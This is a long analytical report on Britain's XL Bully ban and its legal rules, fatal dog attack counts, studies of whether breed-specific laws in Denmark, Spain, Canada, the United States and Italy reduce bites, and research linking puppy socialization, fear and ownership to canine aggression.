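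The law took effect in England and Wales in two stages. Since 31 December 2023, it has been an offense to sell, give away, abandon or breed from an XL Bully, or to have one in public without a lead and muzzle. Since 1 February 2024, it has also been an offense to own one without a certificate of exemption. To get a certificate, owners had to pay £92.40, microchip the dog and insure it against injuring other people. They also had to neuter it, by June 2024 for adult dogs and up to a year later for the youngest puppies. Whoever holds the lead must be at least 16, according to *Ban on XL Bully dogs*, the government's guide for owners. Owners don't have to muzzle their dogs at home.

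Scotland first said it would not adopt the ban. According to Skeptic, owners then sent many dogs there, and the Scottish government reversed its decision within two weeks. It introduced similar restrictions on 23 February 2024 and gave owners until 31 July to apply for an exemption. Northern Ireland required leads and muzzles from 5 July 2024 and certificates by the end of that year.

The insurance rule lasted a little over two years. The only provider was the charity Dogs Trust, which announced in *Companion Club changes* that it would end its cover on 1 July 2026. The government dropped the requirement from the same day, according to *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds* (2026) from Defra, the environment department. Since 1 November 2026, owners in England and Wales have also been forbidden to leave a child under 12 close to a banned dog in a private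 place without an adult. Northern Ireland announced the same two changes, according to 4NI's *DAERA Updates Requirements For Prohibited Dog Owners In NI* (2026).

### How much more often XL Bullies killed

The best available count of XL Bullies comes from owners' applications for exemption from the ban. The government granted about 57,000, according to FTB Chambers' *Judicial Review Challenge to XL Bully Ban Dismissed* (2024). Five deaths in a year among 57,000 dogs is about 88 per million dog-years. The UK had an estimated 11 million dogs in 2023, so the other four deaths come to about 0.4 per million dog-years. The XL Bully's rate is about 240 times as high.

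That ratio depends on uncertain numbers. Some owners never registered their dogs, and some dogs died or left the country before the deadline, so there may have been far more than 57,000 XL Bullies in 2023. The press count of nine deaths is also well below the official totals of about 15 to 20. The table shows how the ratio changes with the numbers of XL Bullies and deaths.

| XL Bully deaths in 2023, out of all deaths | Ratio with 57,000 XL Bullies | Ratio with 150,000 |
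|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 240 | 90 |
| 4 of 9 | 154 | 58 |
| 5 of 20 | 64 | 24 |
| 1 of 9 | 24 | 9 |

The last row shows the result if reporters mislabeled four of the five dogs. Even then, the XL Bully's rate would be far above average. Death certificates rarely name the breed, so nobody can use them to check the reporters' labels. If XL Bullies did cause five of the nine deaths, the country would have needed about six million of them for their rate to equal that of other dogs.

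The small counts also make the ratio uncertain. With 57,000 dogs and five of the nine deaths, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 to 1,200. The data support "many times as high" much better than they support any particular multiple.

Even so, very few XL Bullies killed anyone. Five deaths in a year among 57,000 dogs is one for every 11,400 dogs. If each death involves one dog, about one XL Bully in 1,100 would kill someone over a ten-year life, or one in 3,000 if there were 150,000 dogs. An owner could therefore know dozens of gentle XL Bullies and still misjudge how dangerous the type is.

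### Why the rate might be so high

Size explains some of the difference, because the other 11 million dogs include spaniels and terriers that could hardly kill a healthy adult. If a fifth of those 11 million were large enough to do so and caused all of the other deaths, the XL Bully's rate would be 48 times that of the other large dogs, instead of 240 times that of all other dogs. The lower estimate would fall from 90 times to 18.

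Inbreeding could also contribute. The campaign found that at least half of the American Bullies advertised for sale in the UK had close ancestry from one dog, Killer Kimbo, whose four great-grandfathers were all the same dog. If he carried genes for aggression, he could have passed them to much of the British population within a few years. Skeptic links a second-generation descendant to at least one death in the UK. But if half of all American Bullies descend from him, about half of those that kill should too, even if his line is no more dangerous than any other. Nobody appears to have compared his descendants with other American Bullies, which would be the only way to show that his line is more dangerous.

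The people who chose these dogs may also have differed from other owners. Some sellers advertised with violent imagery and lettering that seemed to drip blood, which would attract people who wanted an intimidating dog. Others promised families a gentle giant, which would attract people unprepared to control an XL Bully. Some owners also barely knew their dogs. An XL Bully that killed a toddler in March 2022 had lived with her family for a week, and one that killed a man that August had been bought only the day before. Nobody has data on enough owners to separate their influence from that of breeding.

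### Deaths since the ban

Press reports give these totals for the UK, by date of attack:

| Year of attack | All deaths | Deaths involving an XL Bully |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 10 or 11 | 5 or 6 |
| 2023 | 9 | 4 or 5 |
| 2024 | 10 | 6 |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| 2026, to mid-August | 4 | 0 |

At least six people died in attacks involving XL Bullies in the first year after certificates became compulsory, about as many as in either of the two previous years. In one of those attacks, police also seized two dogs of an undisclosed type. Most of the deaths since then have been in private homes, where a dog doesn't have to wear a muzzle. At least two of the dogs had exemption certificates. One killed a ten-year-old girl in 2024, and the other a nine-month-old boy in 2025. The new rule on supervising children addresses attacks like these, but police would find it hard to enforce inside a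 home.

The later figures are more encouraging. If XL Bullies had kept killing about five people a year, the chance of three or fewer deaths between January 2025 and mid-August 2026 would be less than 5%. That is some evidence of a real fall, but it is weaker than the percentage suggests because January 2025 was chosen as the turning point after seeing the figures. A different type of bully may also be starting to cause deaths. In April 2026, two dogs killed a three-month-old girl in Redcar. Neighbors identified the dogs as Pocket Bullies, a smaller variety that the law doesn't ban.

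### What the police figures show

Police-recorded dog attacks in England and Wales have kept rising. In *'Our son's jaw was left in pieces after dog attack'*, Fagg, Bish and Rinne report 30,276 offenses in which an out-of-control dog injured a person or guide dog in 2023, 31,276 in 2024 and 32,746 in 2025, an increase of 8% in two years. Their figures cover 42 of the 43 police forces. The increase in 2023 was 21%, from 25,291 to 30,539, according to the BBC's *Police record 21% rise in dog attacks in England and Wales*.

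Other published totals are much lower. Pet Business World reports an earlier BBC count of nearly 22,000 for 2022. The Independent's *XL bully owner savaged in garden by dog* gives 23,064 attacks in the ban's first year, and Vet Times (2026) gives a law firm's count of 16,081 incidents for 2025. Each total comes from freedom of information requests, and the number of police forces that replied varied. The totals can be roughly corrected by assuming that each missing force recorded as many attacks as the average force that replied.

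| Count | Forces that replied | Total | Scaled to 43 forces | Fullest BBC count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet Business World, 2022 | 37 | Nearly 22,000 | 25,600 | 25,291 |
| The Independent, February 2024 to January 2025 | 32 | 23,064 | 31,000 | 31,276 (2024) |
| Vet Times, 2025 | 30 | 16,081 | 23,000 | 32,746 |

Missing forces explain nearly all of the gap in the first two rows, but not in the third unless the forces that didn't reply were unusually large, so the law firm may have counted a different kind of incident. Elliott reports the Daily Mirror's total for 2025 as 29,400, which is about 10% below the BBC's and could also be missing a few forces. Comparing totals from different series could suggest a large rise or fall that never happened.

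A change in prosecution guidance may also have affected the figures. In 2024, the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, advised that an attack by one dog on another could lead to a prosecution. The law had not changed, but the advice could have led police to record more of these attacks. The Independent suggests this partly explains the rise in its own count. The advice should have had less effect on the BBC's figures, which cover only injuries to people and guide dogs. It also can't explain the much larger rise in 2023, before the guidance changed. Police chiefs attribute some of that rise to their own work on dog attacks, which they say led more people to report them.

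These totals couldn't show a modest benefit from the ban. If XL Bullies caused 10% of the offenses and the new rules prevented half of those, the total would fall by 5%, about as much as it rose in 2025. Police don't have to record a dog's breed, so there is no national figure for XL Bullies alone. West Midlands Police did record breeds for some offenses in 2024, and listed 74 XL Bullies, 65 Staffordshire Bull Terriers and 60 German Shepherds. XL Bullies were a minority of these dogs, but they probably had the highest rate per dog of the three breeds, since the other two are almost certainly more common.

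Police in England and Wales seized 4,586 suspected banned dogs of all types between February and September 2024, and put down 848. They had seized 283 in the whole of 2023. By April 2025, they expected to have spent £25 million on kennels and vets' bills. If police spent that much every year and the ban eventually prevented five deaths a year, each death prevented would cost about £5 million, not counting any serious injuries the ban also prevented.

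### The case for the ban and the case against

Campaigners for the ban argue that the public should judge dogs by deaths and severe injuries. They say charities hide the problem by counting bites, because a nip from a Chihuahua and a mauling by an XL Bully each count as one. They accept that muzzles don't protect people in the owner's home, but say the ban's main benefit will come later, when the end of legal breeding causes the dogs to die out.

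Judges have accepted similar reasoning. Opponents told the High Court that most attacks happen at home, where the ban would do little. Mrs Justice Lang replied that the ban's primary aim was to reduce the number of these dogs, and in December 2024 she ruled that the decision to impose it was rational. She found that the government's first assessments of the ban's effects on equality were inadequate, but that a later one met the legal duty. The Court of Appeal has since upheld the ban.

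The government also argued that its case didn't depend on how many XL Bullies there were. According to The Herald, its lawyer said that evidence of a larger population would have made a ban "more, not less, likely". The claim that XL Bullies kill disproportionately does depend on their number, but it would be false only if there were millions of them, so the government is right in practice. The lawyer's argument is weaker, because for a given number of deaths, a larger population means that each dog is less dangerous on average and that a ban affects more harmless dogs.

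The main animal welfare charities and the British Veterinary Association oppose the ban as members of the Dog Control Coalition. They say that breed bans don't work and are unfair to responsible owners, and they want tougher penalties for people who fail to control their dogs. The RSPCA, a member, adds that any dog can bite and that aggression comes from a mix of genes and experience. In *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns*, Mansfield (2026) reports a similar argument from Lisa Sparkes, a criminologist at Bangor University, who wants the law to focus on irresponsible ownership, training and socialization.

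The campaigners' argument is about which dogs kill, and the fact that any dog can bite doesn't answer it. A stronger objection is that people who want an intimidating dog will buy another kind. If they do, deaths caused by XL Bullies could fall to zero while the total number of deaths from dog attacks stays the same. Defining a type by its looks also includes dogs that don't belong to it. In *Removal of 3rd party public liability insurance for XL Bully dogs* (2026), PDSA, a veterinary charity, called for a way to remove wrongly classified dogs from the register. Owners can now ask Defra to withdraw a certificate if they no longer think their dog is an XL Bully.

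The Animal Sentience Committee (2025), which advises ministers on animal welfare, reviewed the decision in a November 2025 report. Everyone it consulted, on both sides, agreed that accurate data on dog bites was critically lacking. Defra first estimated that there were 10,000 XL Bullies, about a fifth of the number that owners later registered. Using that estimate, the ratio calculated above would have been nearly 1,400 instead of 240. The committee concluded that policymakers could not fully understand how the ban would affect dogs' welfare, and that the harm to dogs was much greater than they had expected. It accepted that some dogs are a danger to people, and it did not find that XL Bullies were as safe as other dogs.

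### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have to confirm the type of every dog that kills someone or puts them in hospital. The Animal Sentience Committee supports an investigation similar to an inquest after each attack, and notes that officials miss chances to photograph and measure the dogs or take their DNA. It also recommends a standard severity scale such as Dunbar's. Researchers would then need to count the whole dog population using the same definitions, and compare XL Bullies with large dogs that remain legal, such as Rottweilers and Cane Corsos. They should judge the ban by the total number of severe injuries as well as by those from XL Bullies, because only the total would show whether owners had switched to other dangerous dogs.

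Comparing deaths over time is the more promising way to judge the ban's effect, but it will take years. The police lead on dangerous dogs, Patrick O'Hara, told The Independent to expect "generational change", meaning change over a dog's lifetime. If XL Bullies live for about ten years, the last of the legal ones will die around 2034. Comparing the UK's nations won't help much, because they introduced their rules within months of each other and Scotland and Northern Ireland have very few deaths.

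By then, deaths alone could be informative. Press reports give about 29 deaths for 2022–2024, of which about 13 did not involve an XL Bully. If the total for three years in the mid-2030s were also 13, a drop that large would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Hospital admissions are far more common and could be informative sooner, but only if staff or police start recording the type of dog. Even then, there would be no reliable figures from before the ban for comparison.

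## Whether breed bans reduce bites

American towns and counties have passed more than 1,000 laws restricting or banning pit bull-type dogs since 1984, and officials or voters have overturned more than 300 of them since 2012, according to Tesler and McThomas. These laws, which target dogs by breed or physical type rather than individual conduct, are called breed-specific legislation. Few researchers have tested whether they work. In *Evaluating the prevalence and effectiveness of breed-specific legislation*, Trembath searched six databases and found five studies that met the criteria for review. Three showed some effect and two showed none, and Trembath rated the overall quality of the evidence very low.

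### How a ban could work or fail

A ban can reduce the number of dogs of the banned type and make the remaining ones safer by requiring muzzles and leads. The number usually falls slowly. Trembath counted 513 American ordinances that banned at least one breed, and 338 of them let owners keep the dogs they already had, which means those bans take about a dog's lifetime to have their full effect.

The benefit of a ban also depends on which dogs people get instead. A family that chooses a spaniel over a pit bull probably lowers the risk of a severe bite, but someone who wants an intimidating dog may buy one of a legal breed.

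Muzzles prevent bites immediately, but the law usually requires them only in public. Nilson, Damsager and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites*, found that before a breed ban took effect, 73% of the bites treated in Odense, Denmark, happened in private places. If the banned breeds caused 10% of all bites, and 73% of those also happened in private, muzzling every one of these dogs in public would prevent less than 3% of all bites.

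Owners can also hide a dog or register it as something else, and officials who judge breeds by eye will miss some banned dogs and seize some legal ones. Breeders can breed dogs that fall outside the definition, as the XL Bully fell outside Britain's pit bull ban. Tulloch, who led the research on English hospital admissions, told Vet Times that a dog's build can change within a few generations. A ban could even increase bites if people assumed legal breeds were safe and took more risks with them, though nobody seems to have measured this.

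### How small an effect to look for

Suppose the banned type causes 10% of a city's bites, half the owners of those dogs comply, and the dogs they get instead bite half as often. Bites then fall by 10% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. In a city with 400 treated bites a year, that is ten fewer. Chance alone typically moves a count of 400 by about 20, or 5%, so comparing one year with the next would not reveal the effect.

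More years of data help, but not enough. The table shows how many years of data a researcher would need before the ban, and again after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

| What owners do | Fall in all bites | Years needed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Half comply, and their new dogs bite half as often | 2.5% | 62 |
| All comply, and their new dogs bite half as often | 5% | 15 |
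| All comply, and none of them gets another dog | 10% | 4 |

Studying a larger area can replace the extra years, since the study's ability to detect an effect depends on the number of bites. To detect a 2.5% fall, the researcher needs about 25,000 bites before the ban and nearly as many after it. A whole country could supply that many, but then other changes that affect bites become the main problem. The American rate of emergency visits for dog bites fell by about 7% between 2011 and 2018 without any national ban, almost three times the 2.5% fall in the example.

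The usual way to estimate a ban's effect is to compare the place that passed it with a similar place that didn't. If bites fall by 15% in the first and 12% in the second, the ban accounts for about three percentage points at most. The choice of starting year also matters. Towns often pass these laws after a vicious attack, according to AVMA's *The dangerous dog debate* (2017). If they tend to act after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better with or without a ban.

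### Before and after

Denmark banned 13 breeds in June 2010. Owners of pit bull terriers and Tosas had to have their dogs put down, while owners of the other 11 breeds could keep theirs but had to muzzle and leash them in public. Nilson and colleagues counted dog bites at Odense's only emergency department from 2002 to mid-2015 and found that the average number every six months fell 15%, from 103 to 87.

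After the ban, bites fell by 18% in private places but only 6% in public ones, where the muzzle rule should have helped most. A simple before-and-after comparison would make the ban look successful, but it ignores the existing trend, so the researchers used that trend to forecast how many bites would have happened without the ban. Bites were 7.5% lower than forecast in private places and 22% higher in public ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. The estimates were so uncertain that, in private places, the data were compatible with anything from a 49% fall to a 56% rise.

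Nilson and colleagues correctly conclude that the law had no visible effect on the number of bites, but their data could not have revealed a modest one. They calculate that detecting a 10% fall would take 20 years of data for public places and 54 for private ones, even without an underlying trend. They must have swapped the two figures, because public places had far fewer bites and would need the longer period. The hospital also didn't record breeds, so nobody knows how many of these bites the banned dogs caused.

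Spain passed a dangerous-animals law in 1999 that applied to owners of any breed, then added a list of dangerous breeds in 2002. *Spanish dangerous animals act* (Rosado, García-Belenguer and colleagues, 2007) compared 4,186 treated bites in the region of Aragón before and after the law. In small towns and villages, the rate hardly changed, at 72 per 100,000 people a year before 1999 and 73 after. Around the regional capital, it fell from 18.6 before the law to 14.8 under the general rules and 6.0 once the breed list was in force. The law's effect was not statistically significant.

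The test result is a weak basis for saying the law failed. The test had only two yearly rates from the period with the breed list, and it didn't detect a two-thirds fall in bites in the capital. But the fall isn't evidence for breed lists either. In the region's main towns, the listed breeds made up 4.2% of registered dogs and caused 5.3% of the bites with a recorded breed. Removing all of those dogs would have reduced bites by about 5%, so nearly all of the fall must be due to the general rules on owners, a change in reporting or something unrelated.

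In neighboring Catalonia, hospital admissions for dog bites fell by 38%, from 1.80 per 100,000 people in 1997–99 to 1.11 in 2006–08, after stricter rules took effect in 1999 and 2002. This is one of the larger improvements reported after a breed-specific law. But the rules also covered owners in general, and there was no comparison region. The fall was greatest in less urban areas, the reverse of the pattern in Aragón.

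Some of the other evidence cited is even weaker. According to Rosado and colleagues, the British study most often quoted against the 1991 ban compared three months in one emergency department before the law with three months two years later. Faunalytics' *Breed-Specific Legislation And Bite Injury Severity* reports that hospital admissions in Ireland rose for 15 years after the government restricted 11 breeds in 1998. The Irish data begin that year, so there are no earlier figures to compare. Admissions also rose steeply in England over the same period, so the Irish increase could have happened without the restrictions.

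Creedon and Ó’Súilleabháin (2017), in *Dog bite injuries to humans and the use of breed-specific legislation*, advertised nationally for reports of bites in Ireland. They received 140, of which 40 involved restricted breeds. They found that restricted breeds' bites were no more severe, but a sample of 40 volunteered incidents could easily miss a difference in the rarest and worst injuries. Restricted breeds accounted for 29% of all the bites but only 20% of those that nobody reported to the police. This is some direct evidence that people are more likely to report bites by restricted breeds, which can distort comparisons between breeds.

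### With and without a ban

*Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities* (Wyker and Gupta, 2024) is the largest American comparison of places with and without breed-specific laws. Both authors work for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which opposes such laws. They compared 48 zip codes that had these laws in 2010–2015 with 94 that didn't. Zip codes with a law averaged 104 emergency visits for dog bites per 100,000 people a year, and those without one averaged 99.

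They then matched the two groups on the share of boys aged 5 to 14, the share of rented homes and estimated dog ownership. After matching, the rate was 7.6% higher in places with a law. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 3% lower to 20% higher. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this would rule out a large benefit.

Towns with and without breed laws may have had different bite rates before the laws passed. Wyker and Gupta had no bite rates from that time, and a town with a dog problem is more likely to pass such a law. If the towns with laws had started with 10% more bites and the laws had then prevented 2.5% of them, those towns would still have had a rate about 7% higher, almost exactly what the study found. Data from a single period therefore can't establish the study's conclusion that these laws "have not reduced the risk" of emergency visits. The study also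 grouped outright bans with milder restrictions, which may differ in their effects.

Canadian records have the same weakness. *Animal control measures and their relationship to the reported incidence* (Clarke and Fraser, 2013) compared bite rates from 22 urban municipalities and found no difference between those with and without breed-specific laws. Reported rates ranged from zero to 9 per 10,000 people. They were generally higher in places with more animal-control staff and bigger budgets, so much of the variation probably came from how many bites officials heard about. An effect of a few percent would be undetectable among differences that large.

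Wyker and Gupta also cite research from the Netherlands as evidence that breed laws don't reduce serious injuries. That research described the victims, injuries, circumstances and dogs involved, to help evaluate the Dutch law. These details can show whether a law targets the right dogs, but measuring its effect requires a comparison with bite rates before the law or in places without such a law.

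The best-known result in favor of a ban comes from Manitoba, and it is the only one here that compares bites both before and after a ban and between places with and without one. Winnipeg, the province's capital, banned pit bull-type dogs in 1990, and smaller places followed. A study of all 838 hospital admissions for dog bites in the province from 1984 to 2006 compared Winnipeg with Brandon, a smaller city that never passed a ban. Winnipeg's admission rate was 1.29 times Brandon's before the ban and 1.10 times Brandon's afterwards, a relative fall of 15%. Among people under 20, the ratio fell by 28%, from 1.28 to 0.92.

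The National Canine Research Council's *Winnipeg, Manitoba far behind Calgary in community safety* criticizes this result. Winnipeg's own rate barely changed, from 2.93 to 2.81 per 100,000 people a year. The same research found an 18% fall in a province-wide comparison, but the paper rightly objects that this comparison mostly set Winnipeg against rural areas that had always had higher rates.

The comparison with Brandon is more reasonable, but Brandon has only about 56,000 people. At a rate of 2.5 per 100,000, it would have had one or two admissions a year, or roughly eight before 1990 and 24 after. With numbers that small, chance alone could more than double or halve the ratio between the two cities' rates. The published analysis reports a very low p-value for the change, but data from two cities can't show how much cities' admission rates diverge for reasons unrelated to bans.

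A before-and-after comparison can't show on its own whether a breed ban worked, because the bite rate might have changed without the ban. The National Canine Research Council is therefore wrong to say that the only useful question is whether the outcome was better after the law. By that standard, the Danish ban was a success, because bites in Odense fell by 15%, but they might have fallen anyway. By the same reasoning, a flat rate in Winnipeg could hide a benefit if bites would otherwise have risen.

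### Deaths in Italy

Italy is unusual because it dropped its breed list. *Fatal Dog Attacks in Italy (2009–2025)* counts 54 deaths over 17 years, or 3.18 a year, under rules that make owners responsible for their dogs' behavior whatever the breed. An earlier study found 1.28 a year for 1984–2009, which the newer paper describes as the period of breed-specific rules. Supporters of breed lists could therefore say that yearly deaths rose to about two and a half times the earlier rate after Italy dropped the list.

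The dates don't support this. Italy had breed restrictions only from 2003 to 2009, about six of the 26 years in the first period. At 1.28 deaths a year, about eight people would have died in those six years, too few to show much even if counted separately.

Italy's national dog registry also more than doubled in the past decade, according to the paper. If the number of dogs doubled between the two periods, deaths per dog rose by only about 24%. But some of the registry's growth could come from owners registering dogs they already had. Both death counts also depend on news reports, and recent deaths are easier to find in online archives.

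The types of dogs involved also changed. Bull-type terriers killed nobody in the earlier series. The first death attributed to them was in 2017, and they took part in 15 fatal attacks by 2025. Without those 15, the later rate would still be 2.3 deaths a year, so they explain slightly less than half of the rise. The end of the breed list might have helped these dogs spread, but bully breeds also became fashionable in Britain despite its ban on pit bulls.

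Italy's death figures are also too imprecise to support the case against breed lists. Deaths showed no significant upward trend after the list ended, but the estimated 3% annual rise has a confidence interval from a 2% fall to an 8% rise. An 8% annual rise would more than triple the number of deaths over 16 years.

### How many dogs a ban has to remove

Patronek, Slater and Marder (2010), in *Use of a number-needed-to-ban calculation to illustrate limitations of breed-specific legislation*, make a different argument against bans. The number needed to ban is how many dogs a community must remove to prevent one injury a year. It is the equivalent of a measure doctors often use, the number of patients who must take a treatment for one to benefit. According to the blog Dog Zombie (2010), the paper's figures include 5,128 dogs to prevent one emergency visit, 30,663 to prevent one reconstructive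 operation and 109,495 to prevent one hospital stay.

The idea is useful, but the figure for emergency visits appears to be far too high. It equals 1 / (0.0013 × 0.15), where 0.15 is the share of bites that the banned breed is assumed to cause. The 0.0013 matches emergency visits per *person* in the United States in 2001, but the calculation should use visits per *dog of that breed*. Wyker and Gupta's updated figure of 6,667 dogs has the same problem, because it uses a rate of one visit per 1,000 residents.

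Suppose a city has 100,000 people, 20,000 dogs and 130 emergency visits for dog bites a year. If one breed causes 15% of the visits, it causes 19.5 a year, or one for every 5,128 residents. If the breed makes up 5% of the city's dogs, its 1,000 dogs cause one visit a year for every 51 dogs. If owners replace each banned dog with an average dog of another breed, the city has to ban about 73 dogs to prevent one visit a year. The published formula uses the number of residents instead of the number of dogs, so for the same 19.5 visits it gives 5,128 however many dogs of the breed the city has.

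The estimate of 109,495 dogs removed to prevent one hospital stay also looks too high. American dogs put one person in hospital for roughly every 6,700 to 9,800 dog-years. For a breed with three times the average rate, a community would still need to remove 2,200 to 3,300 dogs, without replacing them, to prevent one admission a year.

The corrected numbers still support part of the argument. Even in the example city, about 50 of every 51 banned dogs would not have sent anyone to the emergency department that year, and a far smaller share would have caused a severe injury. Whether preventing those injuries justifies banning the other dogs depends on how much one values the dogs and their owners' attachment to them, and on how bad the injuries would have been.

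The number needed to ban measures how many dogs must be banned to prevent one injury, so a ban can have a high number and still prevent many injuries. In the example, replacing all 1,000 dogs would prevent about 14 of the city's 130 emergency visits each year. HumanePro's *Repealing Breed-Specific Legislation*, a campaign guide, cites the calculation to argue that such laws do not meaningfully reduce risk, but the calculation can't show that a ban fails.

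### No effect, a small effect or a hidden one

People on both sides tend to confuse the claim that breed bans do nothing with the claim that nobody has shown they work. None of these studies establishes that bans do nothing, because none could reliably have detected a fall of a few percent in bites. The AVMA, which opposes breed-specific laws, says only that nobody has demonstrated that a breed ban reduces the rate or severity of bites.

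The claim that bans do little to reduce the total number of bites is much better supported, though more by arithmetic than by the evaluations. A ban can't prevent more bites than the banned dogs cause, which is often a small share of the total. In Aragón, German Shepherds, which the law didn't list, caused 20% of bites by dogs of known breed after it took effect, against 5.3% for the listed breeds in the main towns. Banning the dogs that bite most often could prevent more bites, but banning a family dog as popular as the German Shepherd would be much harder politically.

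Bans may also prevent some of the rarest and worst attacks. The American and British figures suggest that a type of dog can cause a small share of bites but a large share of deaths. The results from Catalonia and Manitoba fit this idea, since both concern hospital admissions, but neither is strong enough to confirm it.

Death counts alone would rarely be enough to tell whether a breed ban works. A country might have four fatal attacks a year, half of them by one type of dog. If a ban removes half of those dogs and their replacements never kill anyone, deaths fall to three a year. Researchers would need about 55 years of records on each side of the ban to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. They could detect a larger fall much sooner, and the UK's ban on XL Bullies may yet produce one.

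## Rearing, housing and socialization as predictors of aggression

Dogs of the same breed differ widely in aggression, and people often attribute the difference to upbringing. The case for this is strongest in extreme deprivation, since a puppy that meets no people in its first three months may fear them for life. The effects of rearing, housing and training are harder to measure in ordinary pets, because how owners treat a dog depends partly on how it behaves.

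### The socialization period

Puppies most readily learn not to fear people, other animals and places between about 3 and 12–14 weeks of age. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, which McEvoy, Baqueiro Espinosa and colleagues review in *Canine Socialisation* (2022). Puppies tend to approach an unfamiliar person at 3 to 5 weeks, and they become warier after that.

In 1961, Freedman, King and Elliot raised litters in a field with no human contact, except for one week that most of the puppies spent with people. That week began at 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 weeks of age, and the experimenters played with the puppies for half an hour three times a day. Five control puppies did not get this week of contact. The experimenters concluded that unless a puppy met people before 14 weeks, it would avoid them too strongly ever to form a normal relationship. When they retested one control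 puppy after three months of daily contact, it had improved only slightly.

Writers often cite this experiment as evidence of the best age to introduce puppies to people, because those socialized at nine weeks were the most attracted to a handler. But that group had only three puppies. McEvoy and colleagues also point out that isolation experiments can't separate the harm of isolation from the benefit of human contact. The experiments therefore don't show how much a puppy in an ordinary home would gain from meeting fifty people instead of ten, and nobody can ethically repeat them. A later program for laboratory beagles reportedly got adequate results with less than five minutes of human contact a week, but the dogs were judged only by how they reacted to an experimenter. *Puppy Socialisation Experiences in Relation to Age and COVID-19 Lockdown Restrictions* puts the end of the socialization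 period at 12 to 16 weeks, depending on breed and individual.

Surveys of pets suggest that milder differences matter too. In a survey of about 6,000 Finnish dogs, *Inadequate socialisation, inactivity, and urban living environment are associated with social fearfulness*, socialization between 7 and 16 weeks had a stronger association with fear of strangers than any other factor. But the evidence on aggression itself is patchier. Baslington-Davies, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of Scientific Evidence Relating to the Effect of Early Experience*, found 14 papers that linked a dog's first six months to later aggression toward people. Most of the results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of aggression in two groups of dogs. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

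Livestock-guarding dogs raised with very little human contact had five times the odds of aggression, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 30. Dogs from pet shops had 2.4 times the odds of aggression toward their owners (1.2 to 4.7) compared with dogs from breeders. Puppy classes made no clear difference to aggression toward people, even when littermates were compared. Results for the age at which puppies move to a new home are erratic. In one study, puppies that moved at eight weeks were over six times as likely to be aggressive to strangers outdoors as puppies that moved earlier or later. This is probably chance, since it is hard to see why moving in that particular week would raise the risk so much.

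### How fear becomes biting

A frightened dog can retreat, warn or bite. It can't retreat if it is leashed, chained or cornered. If its owner punishes growling, it may learn to stop giving that warning while remaining just as afraid. When a dog bites, the person usually backs off, so the dog may bite sooner the next time.

*Aggressive training breeds aggressive dogs*, a trainers' article from Positively, asserts that harshly trained dogs often stop giving warnings, but it offers no data. The evidence linking fear to aggression is much stronger. *Aggressive behaviour is affected by demographic, environmental and behavioural factors* (Mikkola, Salonen and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,791 Finnish pedigree dogs that had often growled at people, or at least sometimes tried to bite them, with 7,479 that had never done either. Highly fearful dogs had 5.2 times the odds of aggression (4.5 to 5.9)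 compared with dogs that showed no fear.

Some of the fivefold difference comes from how the researchers defined fear. They moved dogs that growled or barked at strangers or strange dogs from the "no fear" group to the moderate one, which left the comparison group unusually peaceful. The true association is probably smaller, though many dogs would have to be misclassified to produce a difference that large.

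A large British survey found little overlap between aggression and fearful behavior such as hiding or running away, according to the National Canine Research Council. Fear may still lead to bites, since a dog that is free to run away has less need to bite. Consistent with this, *A Retrospective Analysis of Dog–Dog and Dog–Human Cases of Aggression*, which covers bites reported to the authorities in northern Italy, classes most aggression toward people in private homes as defensive.

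### Biting dogs and their neighbors in Denver

In *Which Dogs Bite* (1994), Gershman, Sacks and Wright made the best-known comparison of dogs that bit with dogs that didn't. They started with dogs reported in Denver in 1991 for biting someone from outside the household who then needed medical treatment. For each one, they found a nearby dog with no such history by dialing numbers that shared the first five digits of the owner's telephone number. They interviewed the owners of 178 pairs.

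| Factor | Biting dogs | Other dogs | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 76% | 51% | 6.2 (2.5 to 15.1) |
| Child aged 10 or under in the home | 57% | 30% | 3.5 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Chained while in the yard | 32% | 16% | 2.8 (1.0 to 8.1) |
| Not neutered | 57% | 29% | 2.6 (1.1 to 6.3) |
| Never went to obedience school | 88% | 80% | 1.9 (0.7 to 4.9) |

One strength of the design is that the pairs came from the same neighborhoods. Another is that victims probably didn't know whether the dog was neutered when they decided to report the bite. But the 178 dogs account for only 18% of the bites reported that year, and the researchers couldn't reach about a third of the eligible owners.

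To check whether owners had chained dogs that were already aggressive, Gershman and colleagues asked whether each dog had growled or snapped at visitors. Among chained dogs, 53% had, compared with 44% of the others. Because the difference was not statistically significant, they concluded that aggression was probably not the reason for chaining. That conclusion is too strong, because with so few chained dogs the true gap could be as large as 21 percentage points, and growling is a poor measure of whatever leads an owner to chain a dog.

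Half of the biting dogs in the study had no license, compared with 24% of the others (unadjusted odds ratio 3.3). A license can't stop a dog from biting, so this gap must reflect differences between the owners or their circumstances. The adjusted figures in the table don't account for licensing, so the same differences could explain part of the results for chaining and neutering.

The result for males also depends on who gets bitten. Mikkola and colleagues found a much smaller ratio of 1.7 (1.5 to 1.9) for aggression toward people in general. Lord, Loftus and colleagues, in *Risk factors for human-directed aggression in a referral level clinical population*, found a ratio of 1.4 among dogs at a British behavior clinic. According to the National Canine Research Council's summary of a 2001 study of bites to household members, females were at higher risk.

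### What owners report

Owner surveys cover thousands of dogs, most of which have never bitten anyone badly enough to enter a record. Casey, Loftus and colleagues (2014) ran the British survey mentioned above, and the University of Bristol's *How common is aggression in UK dogs* describes the results. Almost 7% of owners said their dog barked, lunged, growled or bit when people came to the house, 5% said it did so on walks, and 3% toward the family. Most of these dogs were aggressive in only one of the three situations. The researchers concluded that it is a mistake to sort dogs into "safe" and "vicious", and that most aggression is a learned response to a particular situation.

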